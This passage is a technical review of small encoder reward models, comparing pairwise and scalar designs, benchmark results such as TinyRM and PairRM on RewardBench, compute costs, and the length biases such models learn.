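MaxLogits thus selects B, even though A beats B in both orders, because B beats C by so much. This is sensible if the size of a win is evidence of general quality, but misleading if C merely has a flaw that is easy to see next to B. In the paper's tests, the choice of method made little difference. In selecting news summaries, MaxLogits reached a ROUGE-1 score (word overlap with a reference) of 47.39, and the other two methods reached 47.29. The paper describes MaxLogits as "much better" than MaxWins, but its figures don't support that, and on one measure in another task MaxLogits came last of the three. The bubble run needs far fewer comparisons, so it seems the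 better default.

Cycles are a bigger problem for the bubble run. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the last response on the list always wins. With the order A, B, C, for example, A eliminates B and then loses to C. MaxWins would produce a three-way tie, so the developer can at least see that something is wrong.

LLM-Blender's software can also give each candidate a scalar reward by comparing it with a fixed reference response. These rewards put the candidates in a consistent order and could be used for reinforcement learning. However, the encoder no longer reads two candidates together, which removes most of the reason for using a joint pair encoder. If two candidates differ by one digit, the encoder compares each with the reference without comparing them directly.

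### Results against models that read one response

For the main test, Jiang and colleagues showed ChatGPT the reference answer and had it compare all 55 pairs among the 11 responses to each of 5,000 instructions. They ranked the responses by number of wins, then calculated the average rank (1 is best, 11 is worst) of the responses each method selected. The last column gives the correlation between each method's ranking and ChatGPT's, multiplied by 100.

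| Method | Texts read together | Average rank of its choice | Correlation with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 6.14 | 0.00 |
| SimCLS | None, it encodes prompt and response separately | 3.50 | 39.89 |
| SummaReranker | Prompt and one response | 3.66 | 41.13 |
| PairRanker | Prompt and both responses | 3.20 | 46.98 |

Always choosing the response from OpenAssistant, the best single language model, gives an average rank of 3.90, which all three trained methods improve on.

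PairRanker's lead is clear, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading. SummaReranker is trained to separate the best candidate from all the others, not to compare pairs, and the paper doesn't specify the encoder used for the two rival methods. SimCLS, a two-tower model, reads the least text together, yet its choices were better on average than SummaReranker's, so something other than joint reading must have affected the results.

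All three methods also agree with ChatGPT more than BARTScore (38.49) does, even though BARTScore provided the training labels and has access to the reference answer. Errors in individual labels probably average out over a large training set.

More specific evidence comes from tasks where one language model wrote all the candidates, as in best-of-N. The table gives the scores of the default output and of the outputs the two rerankers selected.

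| Task and measure | Average length of the target | Default output | SummaReranker | PairRanker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, ROUGE-1 | 70 words | 44.56 | 47.16 | 47.39 |
| Chinese to English translation, BLEU | 31 words | 19.29 | 19.40 | 20.47 |
| Sentences from given concepts, CIDEr | 13 words | 15.48 | 15.29 | 15.86 |

On summaries, the two rerankers are nearly tied. On the shorter texts, SummaReranker barely improves the output or makes it worse, while PairRanker still improves it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that short candidates are more alike, so a model that scores them one at a time has trouble separating them. This is plausible, and attention between responses should help in that case. But the comparison covers only three tasks, and SummaReranker's developers designed it for summaries, so its weakness elsewhere may have little to do with length.

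In RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues found a similar pattern in two much larger models, a joint pair model and a scalar reward model that both start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The joint model scored 94.7% on Reasoning and the scalar model 86.4%, while their scores on Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety were within 2 points of each other. One would expect a gain in Reasoning, which includes nearly identical code pairs. But the two models may have been trained on different data. A third model from the same Llama base, ArmoRM, scored 97.3% on Reasoning while reading one response at a time, so joint reading is evidently not the only way to detect small differences.

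### PairRM's published accuracy

LLM-Blender's model card compares PairRM with GPT-4 and with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model that scores each response separately. The figures are percentages of agreement with the labels.

| Test set | PairRM (0.4B) | UltraRM (13B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J pairs | 59.05 | 59.85 | 61.9 |
| HHH alignment | 84.62 | 83.71 | 88.69 |
| MT-Bench human judgements | 59 | 56 | 63.87 |

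(On MT-Bench, random guessing gives 34%, because a tie is a possible answer.)

A model with 0.4 billion parameters thus roughly matches one thirty times its size. The lead on HHH alignment is two of 221 pairs, which is too small to be meaningful. Two of the test sets are also close to PairRM's training data. Anthropic made both HHH alignment and HH-RLHF, and the team behind Chatbot Arena collected the MT-Bench judgements. The model card credits PairRM's accuracy to joint reading and the quality of its training data, but no experiment measures how much each contributed.

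### TinyRM's fill-in-the-blank task

Pan built TinyRM from ModernBERT without adding a new head. The input contains an instruction, such as "Which response is safer?", followed by "Choice 0:" and one response, a separator, and "Choice 1:" and the other response. It ends with "The better option is choice" and a mask token, which stands for a hidden word. ModernBERT predicts the hidden word, and training makes the correct digit more likely. This kind of fill-in-the-blank task is called a cloze task.

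The loss is the usual cross-entropy for a hidden word:

L = −log P(correct digit | instruction and both responses)

Suppose Choice 0 is the better response, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "0", 0.3 to "1" and 0.1 to all other tokens together. The loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51. If we compare only the two digits, the probability that Choice 0 is better is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Training also reduces the 0.1 on other tokens, which soon becomes negligible.

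This is closer to a scalar head than it looks. ModernBERT computes a vector h at the mask and multiplies it by a list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If e₀ and e₁ are the weights for the two digits, then

log [P("1") / P("0")] = (e₁ − e₀)·h + constant

The right-hand side is a linear layer with one output. An ordinary classification head starts with random weights, whereas e₀, e₁ and the layers that produce h come from pretraining on the same kind of task over trillions of tokens.

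Pan first tried two designs that were more conventional. One put a classification head on either the CLS vector or the average of the token vectors. The other labelled every token of a response as chosen or rejected. She reports that both were "suboptimal" and that the cloze version did significantly better, but gives no figures. She also doesn't say whether the design with the classification head took one response or two as input, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the cloze task or from encoding both responses together. PairRM shows that new layers on top of a joint pair encoder can work well, at least with DeBERTa and more training.

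Pan's example input shows the instruction and the beginnings of both responses, but not the user's question. Anyone reproducing TinyRM should include the question, which matters most for Chat-Hard.

### DoRA and frozen layers

Pan also limited how much of the encoder could change during training. One way was DoRA, a variant of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns an update BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, an update of rank 128 has 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 1,048,576. DoRA also separates the direction of each column from its length:

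W′ = m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

The division gives every column a length of 1, and m is a learned list of new lengths. After training, the developer can merge the result into an ordinary weight matrix, so DoRA doesn't slow down scoring.

The other way was to freeze the lower layers, which keeps general knowledge of language intact while the upper layers adapt. The best number of layers to freeze followed no clear pattern in Pan's results. For Chat, it was 26 of 28 for the large model and 2 of 22 for the base model. For Reasoning, it was 12 for the large model and 17 for the base model.

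Only the Reasoning models used DoRA in the end. Pan reports that it clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning there, and infers that reasoning depends on more than the number of trainable parameters. But a rank-128 update has a quarter as many parameters as a full square matrix, so DoRA may just have kept the model from memorising its 54,600 training pairs. Pan published no ablation that removes DoRA, the frozen layers or the cloze format one at a time.

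### TinyRM on RewardBench

Pan trained separate models, which she calls specialists, for Chat, Reasoning and Safety, and one large model on all the data. Each model made a single pass over its data in batches of 256, so the Reasoning specialists were updated only about 213 times.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
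| One model for everything, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| SteerLM reward model, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

Pan's main claim is that TinyRM rivals models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety, which refers to the 70-billion-parameter SteerLM model. On Reasoning, the large specialist is 0.6 points ahead, well within a sampling error of about 1.6 points either way. On Safety it is 3.5 points behind. On Chat, which the claim leaves out, it is 10.9 points behind. (Pan raised the Chat score to 83.9 by first training on ordinary conversations from OpenAssistant's second dataset. The Chat column needs some caution in any case, because her figure for OpenAssistant's own model doesn't match the published one.)

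The overall score of 86.4 comes from three models with 1.2 billion parameters in total. RewardBench labels its items by category, so Pan could send each item to the right specialist. A deployed system would need another classifier to do that, and its mistakes would lower the score. The fairer comparison with a single reward model is 75.6 against 91.0. Even the three 150-million-parameter specialists did better than the one large model, but that model may have been at a disadvantage because it didn't use DoRA and about 65% of its training pairs were Chat data. Pan also averaged the specialists' weights, but the resulting model didn't perform well in every domain.

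TinyRM read both responses together, while RewardBench's standard procedure has a reward model score them separately. Pan acknowledges that this isn't an "apples-to-apples" comparison. The objection is fair for the SteerLM model, which scored each response separately. But it doesn't justify dismissing the result, since Lambert and colleagues also tested PairRM and chat models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that compare two responses in one prompt. A developer using best-of-N can also give the model both responses, but one who needs a reward for PPO can't use the result directly.

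More seriously, Pan never mentions the order of the responses. The scores make it very unlikely that the chosen response was always Choice 0 in both training and testing, because the model could then have scored 100% by always answering "0". But if she shuffled the order only in training, a leftover position bias could still have raised the scores. Kirin's comparison network showed how large that effect can be. Running every item in both orders would show whether it happened here.

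It is also unclear how Pan selected the models. According to her appendix, she searched over learning rates, DoRA ranks, numbers of frozen layers and a pool of instructions, using a Bayesian method that picks each new setting based on earlier results. She lists the settings behind the published scores but doesn't mention a validation set or give the number of runs. If she chose the settings by their RewardBench scores, those scores are too high. Suppose the scores of 20 equally good settings differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score would average 1.9 points above the mean, three times TinyRM's lead on Reasoning.

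However, this kind of selection can't explain the whole Reasoning score. Half of the score comes from mathematics pairs, where style can reveal the correct response. Even if TinyRM got all of those right, it would need at least 82.4% on the code pairs, where style helps little, to reach 91.2. So unless position bias inflated the score, a 400-million-parameter encoder that reads both programs together can usually identify the one with the bug.

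## What each design costs to run

Reading two responses at a time multiplies the text an encoder has to process. Suppose a language model writes 16 responses of 300 tokens each to a 200-token prompt, and a developer wants to find the best response.

With a 200-token prompt and 16 candidates of 300 tokens each, a scalar reward model processes the prompt with each candidate, which takes 16 passes of 500 tokens, or 8,000 in total. A two-tower model processes the prompt once and each candidate once, for a total of 5,000 tokens. A joint pair encoder processes the prompt with two candidates at a time, which takes 800 tokens per comparison. Comparing all 120 pairs takes 96,000 tokens, or 192,000 if each pair is compared in both orders. If the loser of each comparison drops out, 15 comparisons leave one candidate and take 12,000 tokens.

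A common rule of thumb is that a transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. This excludes embedding parameters, which leaves 304 million in DeBERTa-v3-large and about 43 million in DistilBERT. The last three columns give operations in trillions.

| Design | Passes | Tokens | DistilBERT | DeBERTa-v3-large | 7B decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
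| Two-tower | 17 | 5,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 70 |
| Prompt with each candidate | 16 | 8,000 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 112 |
| Joint, single elimination | 15 | 12,000 | Input too long | 7.3 | 168 |
| Joint, all pairs, one order | 120 | 96,000 | Input too long | 58 | 1,344 |
| Joint, all pairs, both orders | 240 | 192,000 | Input too long | 117 | 2,688 |

Comparing all pairs in both orders with DeBERTa-v3-large takes slightly more computation than scoring each candidate once with a scalar decoder model 23 times its size, so a developer who has enough compute for the pairwise comparisons could run the larger model instead. Doubling the number of candidates to 32 doubles the scalar model's computation but roughly quadruples the computation for comparing all pairs.

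Single elimination avoids most of this computation, but its speed depends on the order of the comparisons. In a bubble run, each comparison depends on the previous winner, so the GPU processes 15 inputs one after another. A knockout tournament also needs 15 comparisons, in rounds of eight, four, two and one, but a GPU can process each round as a batch.

The table somewhat overstates the computation the decoder needs. A decoder's prompt tokens never attend to the response, so a program can process the prompt once and reuse the result for all 16 candidates, which reduces the total from 112 trillion operations to 70 trillion. An encoder has to process the prompt again for each candidate.

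### Measured speed

The rule leaves out attention between tokens. In an ordinary encoder with DeBERTa-v3-large's 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, attention adds about 8% to the rule's estimate at 500 tokens and 13% at 800. The rule also leaves out padding and the time a GPU spends moving data in and out of memory.

Warner and colleagues measured how fast several encoders process 512-token texts on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The last column shows how long each encoder would take at that speed to process the 8,000 tokens in the example.

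| Encoder | Tokens per second | Largest batch that fits | Time for 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 180,400 | 1,096 | 0.04 s |
| ModernBERT-base | 148,100 | 1,604 | 0.05 s |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 70,200 | 236 | 0.11 s |
| BERT-large | 54,400 | 792 | 0.15 s |
| ModernBERT-large | 52,300 | 770 | 0.15 s |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 24,600 | 134 | 0.33 s |

BERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large have the same number of layers and the same width, so by the rule they should need nearly the same compute. But DeBERTa-v3-large is less than half as fast and fits only a sixth as many texts into memory, probably because its attention is more elaborate. The speeds were measured over 8,192 texts, and a batch of only 16 might not use the card fully.

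The saving over a large decoder is also smaller in time than in operations. At its measured speed, DeBERTa-v3-large performs about 15 trillion operations per second. If a 7-billion-parameter decoder, whose larger matrices suit a GPU better, reached 100 trillion, it would score the 16 candidates in 1.1 seconds. That is about three and a half times as long as DeBERTa-v3-large takes, although the decoder performs 23 times as many operations.

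Padding can affect speed as much as the choice of encoder. For texts that average 256 tokens, Warner and colleagues report only 12,300 useful tokens per second for DeBERTa-v3-large, while ModernBERT-large stays at 52,900 because it removes padding before processing. The figures for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are half their full-length speeds, and the paper's list of running times has no entries for them. The researchers seem to have calculated these figures by assuming that every text is padded to 512 tokens. Sorting texts by length before batching them would make the slowdown much smaller.

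Small encoders can also run without a GPU. EvalForge reports that its DeBERTa-v3-base model takes about 40 milliseconds per response on a CPU, or 0.6 seconds for 16 candidates. But a CPU benchmark on the same model card took 78 minutes for 1,865 prompts, most with four responses, which is about 0.6 seconds per response, some 15 times slower. The 40-millisecond figure is probably for short texts, or perhaps a faster machine. Inputs of 500 tokens are likely to take closer to 0.6 seconds each, or up to 10 seconds for 16 candidates.

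### Training cost

Training with the Bradley-Terry loss takes a forward pass for each of the two responses in a pair, then a backward pass through both to calculate the gradients. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a response takes about three times as much computation as scoring it.

Training a joint pair encoder takes no more compute than training a scalar model. In the example, the joint encoder processes 800 tokens per preference pair, while the scalar model processes 1,000 because it processes the prompt twice. The joint encoder needs more compute only when a developer ranks many candidates.

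Memory determines how many GPUs a developer needs. With the Adam optimiser at 32-bit precision, each parameter takes 16 bytes: four each for the parameter and its gradient, and eight for two running averages. That comes to about 1 GB for DistilBERT, 7 GB for DeBERTa-v3-large and 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter decoder. Activations stored for the backward pass take additional memory. Either encoder therefore fits on one consumer card, while full training of the decoder needs several large GPUs. Methods such as LoRA reduce the decoder's requirement considerably, because most of its parameters then need no gradients or running averages.

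EvalForge trained DeBERTa-v3-base on a single RTX 3090, where one pass over 60,700 pairs took about 1.7 hours. DeBERTa-v3-large would take perhaps five or six hours on the same card, judging by its size and measured speed. EvalForge's developer first tried inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, twice the final limit. Each pass would have taken an estimated 9 to 12 hours, but the run crashed after 8.5 hours, before saving its first checkpoint. Doubling the limit can at most double the number of tokens, so something else must have slowed training by a further factor of about 2.6 to 3.5. The most likely cause is a shortage of memory, though the model card doesn't explain the slowdown.

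### What a 512-token limit cuts off

The example just fits into a 512-token input, with the prompt, the candidate and three special tokens taking up 503 tokens. If the candidate had 600 tokens instead of 300, truncation would remove 291 of them, nearly half the response. The reward model would then score the response without the final answer to a mathematics problem, the last lines of a program, or harmful instructions that follow a cautious opening.

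If the prompt contains a long conversation, joining the prompt and response and cutting from the end may remove the whole response. It is better to cut the beginning of the conversation, which keeps the response and the latest question.

EvalForge offers some evidence on how much this matters. In 39% of its held-out pairs, at least one of the two inputs exceeded 512 tokens. Yet raising the limit to 1,024 for testing changed accuracy only from 70.26% to 70.46%, a difference of four pairs. (DeBERTa can run on longer inputs because it encodes the distance between tokens, whereas BERT has no position vectors beyond 512.)

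The ends of responses may still matter. The model had trained on inputs of at most 512 tokens, so it could not learn to use later text. Its labels also came from an AI judge that tends to favour long, elaborate answers, and elaboration is often visible early on. Truncation could do far more harm on a dataset where the last line determines which response is right.

ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens, enough for the 200-token prompt and a response of nearly 8,000 tokens, or two responses of nearly 4,000 each in a joint pair encoder. ModernBERT-large processes 46,800 tokens per second at full length, only 11% fewer than at 512 tokens, because most of its layers restrict attention to nearby tokens. GTE-en-MLM-large, another long-input encoder that Warner and colleagues tested, slows from 38,700 tokens per second at 512 tokens to 16,200 at full length. Total processing time still rises with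 length, and sixteen inputs of 8,192 tokens would take ModernBERT-large about 2.8 seconds.

A model that accepts long inputs may still judge them poorly. In a search test on long documents, ModernBERT-large scored 34.3 after training on short texts and 48.6 after further training on long ones, so a reward model probably also needs long responses in its preference data.

### Reinforcement learning

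How much a small reward model saves depends on what else the system has to do. In reinforcement learning, the language model must first generate the responses, which is slow. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and the GPU must read all of it each time it adds one token to every response in a batch of 16. Generating 300-token responses therefore means reading 4.2 TB. A reward model receives finished responses, so it can process all their tokens together.

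On a GPU that reads 1 terabyte per second and performs 100 trillion operations per second, generating the 16 responses would take at least 4.2 seconds. Scoring them with a 7-billion-parameter decoder would take 1.1 seconds, and updating the language model would take about 3.4. Replacing the decoder with DeBERTa-v3-large, at its measured 0.33 seconds, would cut the total by about a tenth. These figures are rough, but scoring would become the bottleneck only if better hardware changed the proportions a lot. The memory saving may be more useful, since DeBERTa-v3-large needs about 0.9 GB for its parameters, compared with 14 GB for the decoder at the same precision.

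### Reward-guided decoding

In reward-guided decoding, a reward model's scores guide a language model's output during generation, without changing either model's parameters. This can require many more scores per prompt than best-of-N, but the evidence is mixed on whether a small scorer saves a lot of time.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, varied the size of the scorer from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In their method, the language model writes four responses, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The program then makes 12 attempts to improve it:

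1. It cuts the response at a randomly chosen point.
2. The language model rewrites everything after the cut.
3. The reward model scores the new version.
4. The program accepts the new version if its score is higher. If the score is lower by d, it accepts with probability exp(−3.5d), where d is in standard deviations of the first four scores. A drop of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.50.

Each prompt requires 16 scores, but the size of the scorer had no consistent effect on speed. With Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, a mathematics problem took 66.2 seconds with the smallest scorer and 50.7 with the largest. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the times were 106.8 and 108.1 seconds. Differences in the length of the generated text probably account for the first result, since a larger scorer can't itself make the system faster. Memory use fell from 29.6 GB with the largest scorer to 16.4 GB with the smallest.

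Wang and colleagues generated text with standard Hugging Face code rather than vLLM, which is much faster. Faster generation would increase the scorer's share of the time. None of their scorers was as small as a BERT-size encoder.

The scorer matters more when a method scores short pieces of text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large, version 2, to steer language models towards harmless responses, and a DistilBERT model trained on film reviews to steer them towards positive ones. The language model writes 128 tokens in four blocks of 32. It writes 64 alternatives for the first block, 32 for the second, 16 for the third and 8 for the fourth, and the program keeps the highest-scoring alternative for each block.

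The blockwise method requires 120 scores. Best-of-N with 30 complete responses generates the same number of tokens, 3,840, but needs only 30 scores. The paper describes the two compute budgets as identical, which is true only if scoring takes no compute. With a 200-token prompt, the scorer reads about 31,000 tokens in the blockwise method and 9,800 in best-of-N.

By the two-operations rule, a 7-billion-parameter language model needs 54 trillion operations to write the 3,840 tokens. Scoring takes about 2.6 trillion operations with DistilBERT, 19 trillion with DeBERTa-v3-large and 429 trillion with a 7-billion-parameter decoder, eight times as many as the writing. Reusing the decoder's computations for the prompt and the blocks already chosen could reduce its total to about 57 trillion. The encoders have to process the full text again for each score, but they still need fewer operations.

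The extra scores seem to improve the responses. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the blockwise method's responses won 81.0% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary responses on Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 68.7% for best-of-N. A version with 30 alternatives for each block reached 76.0%, so more than half of the gain over best-of-N came from scoring every block.

OpenAssistant's developers trained the DeBERTa model on complete responses, so its scores for partial ones need checking. On 50 prompts, Quamar and colleagues found that the score after the first block correlated at 0.51 with the final score, rising to 0.97 after the third. The method therefore makes more than half of its comparisons where the scores are least reliable. The researchers argue that the first block is still the best place to make them because the alternatives differ most there.

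### Filtering and routing

In data filtering, the responses already exist, so scoring takes nearly all the compute. A million inputs of 500 tokens would take DeBERTa-v3-large 5.6 hours on an RTX 4090, ModernBERT-large 2.7 hours and BERT-base 46 minutes. A 7-billion-parameter decoder running at 100 trillion operations per second would need about 19 hours. For 100 million inputs, the decoder would need 68 more days of GPU time than ModernBERT-large.

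Routing means deciding whether a cheap model's answer is good enough or the question should go to a more expensive model. The scorer runs while the user waits, so it adds delay to every request. A large reward model could cancel out much of the saving from the cheap model, while a small encoder adds little overhead and may not need a GPU. The score must be meaningful for a single response, which requires the separate calibration described earlier.

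### Checking answers against a reference

Small encoders are also useful for marking answers to test questions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trains EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters, to predict whether a model's answer is right, given the question and the correct answer. Scoring one answer takes about 200 milliseconds on an Apple M1, a laptop processor. Training took about 20 GPU hours on roughly a million examples that a larger language model had labelled. People agreed with that model's labels in 97.5% of the cases they checked.

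The usual alternative is a program that searches the response for a phrase such as "Final answer:" and compares what follows with the correct answer. It fails when a model words its answer differently. On the MATH benchmark, this method agreed with the labels 73.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for EuroBERT and 93.6% for Qwen-3 14B, a decoder about 70 times larger than EuroBERT. On 12 of 15 benchmarks, EuroBERT also did better than a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model fine-tuned on the same data with the same amount of computation.

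Some of the accuracies are less impressive than they look. EuroBERT scored 89.8% on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, but most of the answers being graded were wrong. An older encoder-based measure scored 80.0%, probably by marking every answer wrong.

Marking an answer against a reference is also much easier than judging preference. EuroBERT only has to recognise that "2.00" and "2$" are the same answer, without solving the problem itself. A reward model isn't given a correct answer to compare with, and none exists for a poem or a piece of advice.

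## How well small reward models generalise and withstand optimisation

A small encoder saves money only if its scores stay accurate on new prompts and when a developer selects high-scoring responses or trains a model to produce them. Most of the evidence on both points comes from decoders or search engines, so it applies only indirectly to encoder reward models.

### The choice of starting model

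Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 chat models and found that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently made better reward models than Llama 3 models of similar size. Yet in December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were built on Llama 3.

Few developers can try 40 models, so the researchers looked for a way to choose one without testing them all. They compared each model's RewardBench score with its results on 33 standard benchmarks, and many of the correlations were 0.8 or higher. The best single predictor was ANLI, a difficult test of whether one text follows from another. But a benchmark with a high correlation didn't necessarily identify the best few models, and part of the correlation probably reflects model size, since larger models tend to do better on both.

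A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and parameter count identified the top models better than any single benchmark, with about 18% more overlap. The researchers seem to have checked it on the same 40 models they fitted it to, so it may work less well on new ones.

Training a Llama model on example responses greatly improved the reward model built on it, but the later stages of chat training, which include preference training, lowered the reward model's RewardBench score by 3% to 5%. A developer with access to several saved versions of a chat model may therefore get a better reward model by starting from the one saved before preference training.

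All of these models are decoders. Isolating the effect of using an encoder requires an encoder and a decoder that are otherwise the same, and Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) set out to provide such pairs in *Seq vs Seq*. Their Ettin models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, with one encoder and one decoder in each pair. The two models in a pair share the same layers and training data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in the direction of attention and in the pretraining task, which is filling in hidden words for the encoder and predicting the next word for the decoder.

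Weller and colleagues found that, at equal size, encoders did better at classification and search, and decoders did better at generating text. They also converted decoders into encoders by training them to predict hidden words, using two-way attention, on 50 billion more tokens. On MNLI, which tests whether one text follows from another, a converted decoder with 1 billion parameters still did worse than an ordinary encoder with 400 million.

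This is better evidence for encoders than the comparison of BERT with the first GPT, because the training data and recipe are the same, but it doesn't test reward modelling. Judging whether a response answers a prompt resembles judging whether one text follows from another, but it also requires knowing whether the response is true, and that knowledge may depend more on size and training data than on the direction of attention.

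The Ettin encoders are also good candidates. The 68-million-parameter model averages 87.2 on GLUE, compared with 81.5 for DistilBERT, which is about the same size, and 85.2 for BERT-large, which has five times as many parameters. Instructions with responses make up about 1% of Ettin's pretraining tokens at first and 5.4% in the final phase. That is far less than the dedicated training that helped the Llama model so much, but BERT and DeBERTa had no such data.

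### Small decoders and RewardBench 2

The closest alternatives to a small encoder are decoders with fewer than a billion parameters. The smallest in the study of 40 models has 494 million, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 family of ready-made reward models starts at about 0.6 billion. Such a decoder has usually been trained for chat before reward training, which may outweigh an encoder's advantage in attention. A developer could compare the two architectures cleanly by training Ettin's matched 400-million-parameter encoder and decoder on the same preference data with the same loss.

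It would be best to run that test on RewardBench 2 as well as on the first RewardBench, where TinyRM and most of the other models discussed here have published scores. The first benchmark is too easy in places. Nearly all of the 40 chat models scored between 90% and 95% on its Chat category, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. On RewardBench 2, a model usually has to place one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. If the scores of correct and wrong responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, a model that wins 75% of single comparisons would pick the correct response out of four about 54% of the time, and one that wins 90% would do so about 78% of the time. We should therefore expect a drop of 12 to 21 points from the first benchmark to the second even if the new items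 are no harder.

### Six losses on nine encoders

We have to look to search research for a controlled comparison of encoders. In *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026) trained 162 models, one for each combination of nine encoders, six losses and three random seeds. Each model is a cross-encoder with a linear layer on the CLS vector, the same design as a scalar reward model.

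Several of the losses are also familiar:

- **Binary cross-entropy** is the loss of Sun and colleagues' win-or-lose classifier, with relevant passages as the wins.
- **Hinge loss** is max(0, 1 − Δ), where Δ is the relevant passage's score less the irrelevant one's. It pushes the scores apart like the Bradley-Terry loss, but stops once they differ by 1.
- **InfoNCE** compares one relevant passage with several irrelevant ones. With a single irrelevant passage it is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss.
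- **MarginMSE** trains the model to reproduce a teacher's score difference. If the teacher gives two passages 2.0 and 1.2 and the model gives them 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16.

The last two losses in the study train the encoder to reproduce a large language model's ranking of 50 passages.

The table shows results on BEIR, a collection of 13 search tasks from outside the training data. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten results.

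| Encoder | Binary cross-entropy | Hinge | InfoNCE | MarginMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 17M | 31.9 | 39.1 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| MiniLM, 33M | 45.6 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Ettin, 68M | 37.2 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| BERT-base, 110M | 46.5 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| ELECTRA-base, 110M | 44.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, 125M | 46.1 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Ettin, 150M | 45.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 52.7 |
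| DeBERTa-v3-base, 184M | 48.4 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 52.5 |

Replacing BERT-base with DeBERTa-v3-base gains 1 to 2 points, depending on the loss, while replacing binary cross-entropy with MarginMSE gains 4 to 5 points with either encoder. The loss therefore mattered more than the encoder, at least among encoders of similar size. A 33-million-parameter MiniLM with a good loss also did better than DeBERTa-v3-base with a poor one.

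Not all of that gain comes from the loss, because MarginMSE also had a teacher and InfoNCE had harder irrelevant passages. Binary cross-entropy and hinge can be compared more fairly, since both used the same pairs. Hinge did better with every encoder, even though Morand and colleagues had chosen the learning rates using binary cross-entropy. Sun and colleagues' classifier beat the Bradley-Terry loss on noisy labels and frozen embeddings, but lost to it on nearly clean labels, which is consistent with the hinge result if labels in search data are mostly right. The results from search are a reason to keep a loss on comparisons when fine-tuning a whole encoder on fairly clean preferences.

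The hinge loss matched or beat training on the large language model's rankings when Morand and colleagues gave it the same hard passages as InfoNCE. On search tasks unlike the training data, the 150-million-parameter Ettin scored 56 with the hinge loss and 53 with the rankings. But InfoNCE collapsed when the researchers drew its irrelevant passages from a search engine's top 50 results instead of the top 500. Many of the top 50 were probably relevant but unlabelled. NormBT could have the same problem with close pairs whose labels are unreliable.

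Morand and colleagues' ranking of encoders needs correcting before it is used for reward modelling. It puts ELECTRA first and DeBERTa-v3-base fourth, with no significant differences among the top five, but its average ranks can be reproduced exactly from only the three test sets that most resemble the training data. On BEIR, a set of unfamiliar search tasks, DeBERTa-v3-base comes first with five of the six loss functions, and it does about as well on LoTTE, another such set. DeBERTa's small lead on unfamiliar tasks is more relevant to reward modelling than the published ranking.

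None of this work involved preferences, and the researchers cut passages off at 256 tokens, which is shorter than many chatbot responses. MarginMSE is the most interesting loss to carry over to reward modelling, with a large reward model as the teacher and a small encoder as the student. It might not help much, since soft targets barely changed the accuracy of DeBERTa-v3-base in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*.

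### Length and style as substitutes for quality

A reward model can rank many preference pairs correctly without measuring quality, because good responses often share features that are easier to detect, such as length and surface patterns. OpenAssistant's models seem to have relied on both.

Small models plausibly rely on such features more, and there is some evidence of this from decoders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, and finds that smaller language models extrapolated more strongly from length. Correcting for length during training changed the results but didn't stop quality from falling under heavy optimisation, and may have made the decline worse, perhaps because a model that can no longer use length relies on some other shortcut.

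Overall accuracy can hide a bias towards longer responses. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 57% of test pairs. A model that ranks 85% of those pairs correctly, but only 50% of the rest, has an overall accuracy of 70%. That looks respectable for human preference data, but the model does no better than chance when the better response is shorter. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups takes little effort and reveals the problem. The bias matters more in best-of-N sampling than in the test set, because one of 64 candidates is nearly always much longer than the rest.

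### Four hand-made features

If a reward model picks up such cues anyway, a developer could supply them openly. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add four numbers to the encoder's summary vector:

- the response's length,
- a toxicity score from a separate classifier,
- a marker for whether the response is a refusal,
- the similarity between the prompt and the response, from a small embedding model.

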